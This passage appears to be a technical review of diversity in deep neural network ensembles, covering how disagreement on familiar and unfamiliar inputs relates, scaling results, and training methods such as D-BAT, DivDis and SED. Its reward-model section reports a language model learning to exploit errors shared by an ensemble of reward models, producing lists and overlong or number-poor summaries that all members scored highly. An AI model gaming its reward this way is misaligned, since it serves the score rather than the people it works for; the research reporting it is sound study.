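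The matching lines can be used to estimate accuracy on shifted images without labels. The better of Baek and colleagues' two methods was off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on the eight shifts with a strong line, and by about 5 on the two exceptions. Their introduction gives the error as 2 points or less where the line holds, but it was larger on CIFAR-10.2. Taking disagreement as the error was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same eight shifts, so Jiang and colleagues' equality is much less accurate on shifted data than the line is.

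The exceptions matter to anyone who hopes to change one diversity without the other. On the tissue images, networks with the same ID accuracy varied widely in accuracy on shifted images, and ID agreement was a poor predictor of agreement on those images. A strong fit across 150 networks of very different quality also doesn't rule out smaller differences between equally accurate ensembles.

All of these shifts keep the known classes, so the study doesn't test whether the relation holds on new ones. The part of the finding about accuracy could not carry over, since accuracy on new classes is always zero. Agreement can be measured without labels, so running the same CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers would show whether the part about agreement does.

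### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST, varying the networks' width and the number of training images, and measured their diversity with JSD. Ensembles of larger networks had lower JSD, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. JSD was always higher on pictures of clothing than on digits, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

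With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, wide networks trained on few images had a lower JSD on the house numbers than on CIFAR-10. So did narrow networks trained on many images. In both cases, AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Wide networks trained on many images detected the OOD data well. Network size alone therefore doesn't determine the gap in JSD, and Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause open.

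Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already averages many predictions internally, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. To show the effect, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged each group and treated the averages as members. As the groups grew from one network to 12, JSD on house numbers fell sharply towards zero and AUROC slowly declined. Averaging should have this effect, because averages of large groups converge on the same prediction. But part of the drop in JSD occurred because the number of groups fell from 24 to two, which lowered the maximum possible JSD with ten classes from 3.32 bits to 1 bit.

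It is less clear whether real networks average in this way. Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide MNIST network, and their JSD came close to that of a separately trained ensemble. But the procedure selected the subnetworks to differ from each other, so the result shows that diverse subnetworks exist without showing that the full network averages them. Kirsch also says the result doesn't prove the hypothesis.

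In Kirsch's own MNIST ensembles, JSD fell on the clothing images as the networks grew wider, but it fell proportionally most on ordinary digits. The average gap between the two sets shrank, yet AUROC improved slightly, which is the most useful result for an alarm. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If JSD drops from 0.02 to 0.002 bits on familiar images and from 0.20 to 0.10 on unfamiliar ones, the gap nearly halves, but the two sets of scores may well overlap less.

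In the largest study of the question, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured diversity as the improvement in log loss from geometric averaging. They used 72 combinations of public models, as well as small models of their own. Diversity shrank in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore had 17% to 37% less diversity. On specialised text, such as chess games, music notation and chemical formulas, diversity was higher but also fell roughly as a power of model size.

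This need not make disagreement less informative. In the Delphi models, one of the public families, a tenfold increase in size reduced diversity by 37% but reduced the avoidable error remaining after averaging by about 53%. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the models' avoidable error. That share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Because every text has a correct next piece, this is evidence about shifted data and not about new classes.

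Some architectures suppress disagreement regardless of their size. In the graph networks studied in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, each layer smooths information across neighbouring points, which limits how far ensemble members can diverge. In classification, JSD rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Errors grew under distribution shift, but averaging the members' predictions improved log loss there by less than 3%.

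### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Designers usually pick the settings that work best for one network and use them for every member of an ensemble. In their 2025 study, Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead picked the settings that gave the averaged model the lowest validation loss. They tested this on photographs, molecules, forest maps and news articles, with ensembles of four or eight members.

One setting was weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. On three of the four tasks, the best weight decay was lower for the ensemble than for a single network. Weaker regularisation allows more diversity, but the members themselves also improved. On the molecules, better members account for the ensemble's whole gain, since their average error fell from 20.10% to 19.28% while the ensemble's fell from 19.22% to 18.47%.

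Joint early stopping, which ends training when the averaged model stops improving, had a clearer benefit. Members trained for longer, and the ensemble made fewer errors than when each member stopped on its own. Diversity fell on the forest maps, rose on the news articles and hardly changed on the other two tasks, so longer training had no consistent effect even on ID diversity. Fredsgaard and Schmidt didn't measure diversity on OOD data.

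They trained four-member BatchEnsembles on nearly all of CIFAR-10 and varied only the starting values of the members' small vectors. With normally distributed values (standard deviation 0.5), JSD was 0.017 and the error was 7.8%. With random signs, JSD was 0.106 and the error was 8.1%. Ensembles of about equal accuracy can thus differ sixfold in ID diversity. For comparison, a deep ensemble had a JSD of 0.086 and an error of 6.7%.

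These figures also suggest that starting values explain the conflict between the BatchEnsemble studies better than dataset size does, at least for ID diversity. Random signs produced plenty of diversity with almost the full training set, so Thuy and Benoit's members could have been diverse without the small dataset.

### Reward models with a shared base

Training language models on human preferences gives a practical test of OOD diversity. A reward model is a network that scores an answer by predicting how much people would prefer it. Developers train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the reward model scores text unlike its training examples, and an answer can get a high score because of the reward model's errors. An ensemble of reward models helps if its members make different errors.

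Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of making ensemble members differ. Reward models are first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on human preferences. The researchers pretrained a network five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

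The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On the task of summarising online posts, the largest models reached 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed about answers selected for their high scores. Given 16 candidate summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries as the best more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, and they overrated the answers that one of them had selected.

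The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the language model before any selection.

| Scorer (largest size) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one shared base | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Different pretraining seeds gave more than twice the gain of different fine-tuning seeds, but they required five pretraining runs. These results do not show that different pretraining seeds raise OOD diversity without changing ID diversity, because equally accurate models can still disagree on many ID comparisons.

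Even ensemble members pretrained from five different seeds made the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against such an ensemble to give helpful answers, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In a summarization task, its summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers. All the members scored these outputs highly, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolated in the same way far from their training data.

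Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later measured how much diversity a shared history costs. They trained small language models together up to some point and then let them continue separately. If the shared part is a fraction $s$ of the training, the share of diversity lost is about

$$0.857\,s^{0.445}$$

Models that share the first tenth of their training lose about 31% of the diversity of independent runs. Sharing the first half loses 63%, and sharing the first nine tenths loses 82%, so most of the loss comes early. When models share the first 62.5%, ordinary continued training keeps about 30% of the diversity. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights, keeps a quarter to a half of that, or roughly 8% to 15%. The measurements come from ordinary web text, but they may help explain why different fine-tuning seeds add so little diversity.

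A shared base isn't always a disadvantage. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on image styles, disagreement between networks often matched their error more closely when they started from pretraining than when they started from random weights. Those tests used ordinary images, whereas a language model in training moves towards outputs that its reward models score too highly.

### Changing OOD diversity alone

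The two diversities need not rise and fall together. Suppose each member predicts a number, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, from two features of the input, and that $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. Training brings $w_1$ to the same value in every member. Because $w_2$ has no effect on the training error, training never changes it, and each member keeps its random starting value. On in-distribution inputs, where $x_2 = 0$, the members agree exactly. On an input with $x_2 = 3$, their predictions vary three times as much as the starting values of $w_2$.

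Doubling the spread of the starting weights doubles the members' disagreement on unfamiliar inputs but leaves them in perfect agreement on familiar ones. With long enough training, weight decay shrinks $w_2$ to zero in every member and so removes the disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the general version of this argument. If the training objective fully determines the prediction, the members' disagreement vanishes with enough training, regardless of how much is still unknown. If it doesn't, the disagreement reflects the scale of the starting weights. With starting weights of standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's variance differs from that of exact Bayesian inference by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread of weights considered plausible before training. That factor can be arbitrarily large or small.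 The two cases are less distinct in real networks, where starting values can change ID diversity too, as the BatchEnsemble results show.

How closely the two diversities are linked therefore depends on the shift. They are closely linked on new photographs of known classes and under moderate corruption, so a designer who makes the members more accurate should expect less disagreement on both sets. In these cases the drop in disagreement is mostly good, because errors fall too. Mariet, in *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, finds that diversity goes with lower ensemble loss, though less strongly on OOD tasks. The link between the two diversities is weaker under larger shifts, such as tissue images or text that a language model has learned to exploit.

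No comparable law holds for new classes. Larger networks lowered both diversities on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the gap between the two can change sign. An ensemble's ID diversity therefore poorly predicts its behaviour on new classes, and a designer who changes the network's size, regularisation or pretraining has to measure OOD diversity again.

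## Training members to disagree only on unfamiliar inputs

Independent training leaves disagreement to chance, because nothing in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) mentions it. A designer can add it. The simplest version rewards disagreement on the training examples:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean member loss} - \lambda \times \text{diversity}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the members train independently, and a negative $\lambda$ penalises disagreement. This version works badly for modern networks, so later methods use other inputs on which members can disagree.

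### Rewarding diversity on the training examples

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and two colleagues trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on four image datasets. They tried four measures of diversity in the loss, including JSD and the Jensen gap. (Their own symbol has the opposite sign, so negative values reward diversity, and one of their captions reverses it.)

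| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalising diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | As good or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy when trained independently. Rewarding the Jensen gap lowered this to 71.10% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 70.16% at $\lambda = 0.9$.

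Rewarding diversity can harm ensembles of large networks because these networks are already right and confident on most images. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can differ only if at least one becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.50, the average falls to 0.87 with no benefit. The reward would do no harm if it separated members only where they are wrong, but nobody knows during training which test images those will be. When the researchers checked where the extra diversity appeared, they found that an ordinary ensemble would already have classified most of those images correctly. The same was true of small networks, but they make more hesitant and wrong predictions that diversity can improve.

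Mixing architectures can also create diversity, and it need not make any member worse. The same study built more than 1,000 such ensembles. Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed ones did slightly better, but the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which rarely disagreed.

These results cover accuracy, log loss and calibration, but not how well the ensembles detect new classes. The researchers also note that diversity methods have reportedly improved large networks when extra training data were available.

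### Members that cancel each other out

If the diversity term is the Jensen gap and $\lambda = 1$, the loss becomes the loss of the averaged model, which is the model the user will deploy. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé et al., 2023) compared this joint training with independent training for eight architectures on ImageNet. Joint training was less accurate for every architecture, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly.

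They blame what they call learner collusion. Suppose two members both predict 12 when the true value is 10. Adding 5 to one prediction and subtracting 5 from the other gives 17 and 7. The average is still 12 and its squared error is still 4, but diversity has risen from 0 to 25, even though the members have learned nothing new and each is now less accurate on its own.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for symptoms of this on four tabular datasets where the models predict a number:

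- Diversity on test data rose sharply as $\lambda$ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
- Subtracting each member's constant offset from the ensemble, which leaves the average prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at $\lambda = 1$.
- Dropping some members at random raised the error sharply near $\lambda = 1$ but hardly at all at lower values.

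When $\lambda > 1$, the loss has no minimum, because members can keep lowering it by moving their predictions further apart. Numerical predictions avoid the difficulty with confident classifiers because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but this cancellation also makes collusion easy.

### Disagreement on random inputs

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, moved the reward away from the training data. Their networks predict a number, and the loss is

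$$\text{mean member loss} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\text{variance of the members' predictions at } x\right]$$

where $Q$ is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. The choice of $Q$ has a worst-case justification. If there are $N$ possible inputs and the unfamiliar data consist of just one of them, the KL divergence from those data to $Q$ is $\log N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, so its worst case is higher.

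This guarantee is weak when there are many possible inputs. One of the paper's tasks has about 32,000 possible DNA sequences, so the worst case is 15 bits. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the worst case is 24,576 bits, and almost every image drawn uniformly from all possible images is static.

The value of $\gamma$ should be the largest that doesn't worsen the loss on ID validation data, to protect performance on familiar inputs. The table gives the log loss of four-network ensembles, where lower is better and values can be negative. One task was to predict how strongly a protein binds to a DNA sequence, with the strongest 10% held out as OOD. The other was to predict men's ages from photographs, with the oldest 10% held out.

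| | No reward | Reward on training inputs | Reward on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, ID | −0.427 | −0.432 | −0.431 |
| Binding, OOD | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.715 |
| Age, ID | −0.219 | −0.230 | −0.231 |
| Age, OOD | 1.310 | 1.263 | 1.129 |

Rewarding disagreement on inputs outside the training set, instead of on the training inputs, improved results on the OOD data without hurting them on the ID data. The gains were smaller on a second split of the DNA sequences, and the method improved OOD log loss on six of nine standard datasets. All of these held-out inputs have correct answers, so they are shifted data.

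Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, adapted the idea to classifiers. They feed the members images of random noise, scale each member's logits to length 1, and place them side by side in a matrix $\tilde{Y}$. The reward is

$$\log\det(\tilde{Y}^{\top}\tilde{Y})$$

For two members the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their logits. It is 0 when the logits are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles. Familiar images are used only in the ordinary loss, so the reward doesn't directly push members to disagree on them. The table compares ensembles of five small ResNets trained without and with the reward. A TreeNet's members share their lower layers. AUROC is computed from the averaged model's top-class probability, with TinyImageNet as the OOD data.

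| Ensemble | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% → 93.3% | 54.3% → 57.9% | 0.980 → 0.982 | 0.798 → 0.919 |
| TreeNet | 91.9% → 91.6% | 52.3% → 54.5% | 0.947 → 0.995 | 0.799 → 0.877 |
| BatchEnsemble | 90.5% → 90.4% | 51.2% → 54.5% | 0.928 → 0.991 | 0.497 → 0.614 |

On CIFAR-10, the reward barely reduced accuracy, and detection improved most in ensembles whose members share weights. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. Decorrelating the members on the training images gave far worse results, with an accuracy of 62.3% and an AUROC of 0.729.

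The AUROC figures should be read with some caution. The TreeNet and BatchEnsemble results on CIFAR-100 vary widely over three runs. The ordinary deep ensemble's AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10 is also surprisingly high, given that OpenOOD's average for a single network on similar near-OOD sets is about 0.88. Differences in how the images were resized might explain some of that gap.

Replacing the noise with real TinyImageNet photographs removed the benefit on corrupted images, where the TreeNet's accuracy was 52.0%. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that a fixed pool of photographs works less well than an endless supply of new noise. The noise may also have helped because several of the corruptions are themselves noise, so the training resembled the test.

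### Contradicting an earlier member

With real photographs, ensemble members can disagree about which image features matter. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) use this in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, which is unrelated to Wang and Wang's paper of the same main title. Their method, D-BAT, trains one network normally, then a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on a set of unlabelled OOD images. Training both at once was unstable.

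With two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty for agreement on an OOD image is

$$A = -\ln\left[p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that labels drawn from the two networks differ. With more than two classes, the method reduces them to two options, the class that one network predicts and all other classes combined. The second network minimises its ordinary loss plus $\alpha A$.

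Suppose the classes are bolt and nut. The ID input is a labelled photograph of a bolt, and the OOD input is a photograph of a spring. The first network gives "bolt" a probability of 0.90 for the spring. The table shows four possible second networks, with $\alpha = 0.2$, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment below.

| Second network | P(bolt), bolt photo | P(bolt), spring photo | Ordinary loss | $A$ | Total |
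|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on both | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| Unsure about the spring | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Contradicts on the spring | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Contradicts on both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.34 |

The network that contradicts only on the spring has the lowest loss. The penalty also favours confident contradiction over doubt, and contradiction gives a higher JSD. On the spring, JSD is 0.15 bits for the unsure network and 0.53 bits for the one that contradicts.

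Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the disagreement set, and tested on CIFAR-100. The D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on the known classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble often gave its top class a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensemble's top probability was usually below 70%. The lower confidence on OOD images is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show better detection, since confidence on familiar images may have fallen too.

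Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a second network could contradict the first on every OOD image by using exactly the same features and reversing its answers. Their method, DivDis, therefore penalises the mutual information between two members' predictions across the OOD set. With two equally common classes, the mutual information is 1 bit if the members always agree or always contradict each other, and 0 if their predictions are independent, in which case they disagree half the time.

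A member that gave every OOD image the same label would also have zero mutual information with the other members. To prevent this, DivDis includes an optional penalty that keeps each member's mix of labels close to an expected mix. The ordinary loss on the labelled data again keeps the members in agreement on ID inputs.

In DivDis, Lee and colleagues use the disagreement to choose between members rather than to flag unfamiliar inputs. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, one member may learn to recognize the animal and another the background. A person then labels a few images the members disagree on, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the member that gets them right. With four such labels, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

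### Unlabelled batches that mix old and new

A clean set of unfamiliar images is often unavailable, but a system in use collects unlabelled inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, give the example of a hospital whose weekly X-rays may show a new disease. They start with copies of one trained classifier and assign each copy a single label for the whole unlabelled batch. In a sorting station, one member would be trained to label everything in the batch "bolt", another "nut" and a third "washer". Each member also keeps training on the correctly labelled data, and the ordinary classification loss is used for both the batch and the labelled data.

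Stopping training early keeps members from learning to disagree on familiar inputs. A member is slow to learn to call a familiar nut "bolt", because that label conflicts with all the correctly labelled nuts. It learns to call a spring "bolt" quickly, because there are no labelled springs to conflict with that label. Training stops when accuracy on ID validation data is highest. A suitable stopping time provably exists for a two-layer network on data that form clean clusters.

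The detection score is the average distance between the members' probabilities. The table gives AUROC when half of a dataset's classes are known and the other half are new. For comparison, the middle column shows a single classifier trained to tell the labelled data from the unlabelled batch.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Classifier for the batch | Trained disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
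| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of new-class images wrongly flags 43% of familiar ones when the ensemble is trained to disagree, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble. Size doesn't explain the gain, because the ordinary ensemble had five networks and the one trained to disagree had only three. The conditions were favourable, though, because half of each unlabelled batch showed new classes and the new-class test images came from those same classes. The method also can't flag the first image of a new class when it arrives, because it has to collect a batch and retrain.

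### Hard training images as a substitute

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without unfamiliar images. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's penalty to the training images themselves but weights each image by its difficulty:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is its mean loss over the current batch. If the mean is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and an image with a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.2. Early in training, when the mean might be 4, a loss of 2 gets a weight of only 0.125, so the penalty grows as the ensemble becomes reliable. To save computation, each step compares one random pair of members and updates only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

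The detection score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability any member gives to that class. If every member is fully confident, the score equals the number of different labels they predict. The table compares five-member ensembles trained on ImageNet, with OpenImages-O as the OOD set.

| Ensemble | ID accuracy | Labels per ID image | Labels per OOD image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
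| Deep ensemble | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.589 |
| D-BAT penalty on separate images | 85.2% | 1.11 | 1.91 | 0.939 |
| SED | 82.9% | 1.36 | 4.11 | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement over 0.589 comes from the choice of score. The deep ensemble's members also share all but their last two layers, so they differ too little for the original score to work well. With the averaged model's top-class probability as the score, the same ensemble reaches 0.911, and one whose members have different training settings reaches 0.923. Training for disagreement therefore improves on the best ordinarily trained ensemble by about 0.02.

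More diversity than D-BAT's penalty produces also bought very little. SED's members predicted more than twice as many labels per OOD image, for an extra 0.002 in AUROC and 2.3 points less accuracy. Even these gains may be optimistic, because Rubinstein and colleagues chose the ensembles that detected best on the OOD test sets. (Their appendix lists the same AUROC beside an accuracy of 85.3%, which seems to belong to a different ensemble.)

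### Disagreement that leaks into familiar data

SED has no separate inputs on which to train disagreement, so its goals of accuracy and disagreement conflict on every hard training image. In an extreme case, the five members of the ensemble that best detected corrupted ImageNet photographs predicted five different labels on essentially every image, familiar or corrupted, and the ensemble's accuracy on familiar images was 1.0%. It still had the best AUROC on lightly corrupted images, 0.681, because its probabilities were slightly more spread out on them. Choosing an ensemble by detection alone would therefore have selected this one despite its 1.0% accuracy.

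Familiar objects in the disagreement set cause a subtler leak. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many in the common OOD sets. Suppose D-BAT's disagreement set contains as many bolts as the training set does, and the first network gives them a probability of 0.96. If the second network gives bolts a probability $q$, it minimises

$$-\ln q - \alpha \ln(0.96 - 0.92\,q)$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.96/\left(0.92(1+\alpha)\right)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second network gives bolts a probability of 0.87, which does little harm. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives them 0.52, and with $\alpha$ slightly above 1, it classifies them as nuts. Halving the number of bolts in the disagreement set would double the $\alpha$ needed for the same effect.

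The test for leakage is to compare the ensemble's label disagreement and JSD on held-out ID images with those of an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Accuracy alone may not reveal leakage, because the majority can be right even when some members disagree. In a small example by Jain and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 3 to 10 made the ensemble uncertain everywhere, but its average prediction stayed accurate on familiar inputs.

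### Disagreement tied to the OOD images used in training

A network can satisfy a disagreement penalty by learning to recognise the disagreement set. If all the OOD training images were of static, the second network could detect static, reverse its answer there and otherwise copy the first. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to produce different features when it is easier for the network to tell the disagreement set from the in-distribution data.

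They also measured how much D-BAT's accuracy depends on the images in the disagreement set. The table gives accuracy on shifted test data for ordinary training, for D-BAT with unlabelled images like the test images, and for D-BAT with unlabelled images of another kind. In the first two tasks, a simple clue such as colour predicts the label perfectly in training but is useless in the test.

| Test | Disagreement set like the test | Another disagreement set |
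|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Cancer tissue from another hospital | 80.9% → 91.9% | 80.9% → 85.9% |

All of the benefit carried over for the coloured digits, about a third for the joined images, and a little less than half for the tissue. The transfer of trained disagreement therefore has to be measured for each application.

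A designer can test whether the members have learned a general response to unfamiliar objects by dividing the available ones into kinds, training with some, measuring OOD diversity and AUROC on the others, and then rotating. For example, a sorting station might train with gears and test on springs, then do the reverse. If the gain over an ordinary ensemble appears only on the kinds used in training, the members have learned only those objects. The kinds reserved for the final test should stay out of this process, as in any other tuning.

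A useful second check is to train a classifier to separate the ID images from the disagreement set. If it succeeds easily, the ensemble could be using the shortcut of recognising the batch. In the experiments by Țifrea and colleagues, such a classifier did worse than the trained ensemble, so recognising the batch was not enough to explain the ensemble's performance there.

### A score that rises because it was the target

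If a loss rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, high OOD diversity on similar inputs mostly shows that training worked. For example, if three confident members label every spring "bolt", "nut" and "washer" respectively, their OOD diversity is 2/3, the maximum for three such members. Țifrea and colleagues assign labels this way, and rightly judge the ensemble by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Its $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ score would be high almost by construction, so the score would be little evidence of whether the ensemble detects springs better than an ordinary one.

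The ensemble should be judged by a measure that is not part of its training loss, such as AUROC on classes of object not used in training. It should be compared with an ordinary ensemble that uses whichever score works best for it. The SED results show that using the same diversity score for both ensembles can exaggerate the gain more than tenfold.

Designers can test for empty diversity by looking for the symptoms that Jeffares and colleagues describe. If an ensemble averages its members' logits, a designer can calculate each member's average offset from the ensemble's logits on the OOD set and subtract it from that member's logits. This leaves the ensemble's prediction on every image unchanged. If most of the disagreement disappears, it came mainly from the members' fixed preferences for different classes, not from their responses to individual images. Fixed preferences that appear only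 on unfamiliar inputs can still help detect those inputs, but they are not evidence that the members have found different explanations of the training data. Designers can also drop members at random, because a sound ensemble should lose little accuracy when one is missing.
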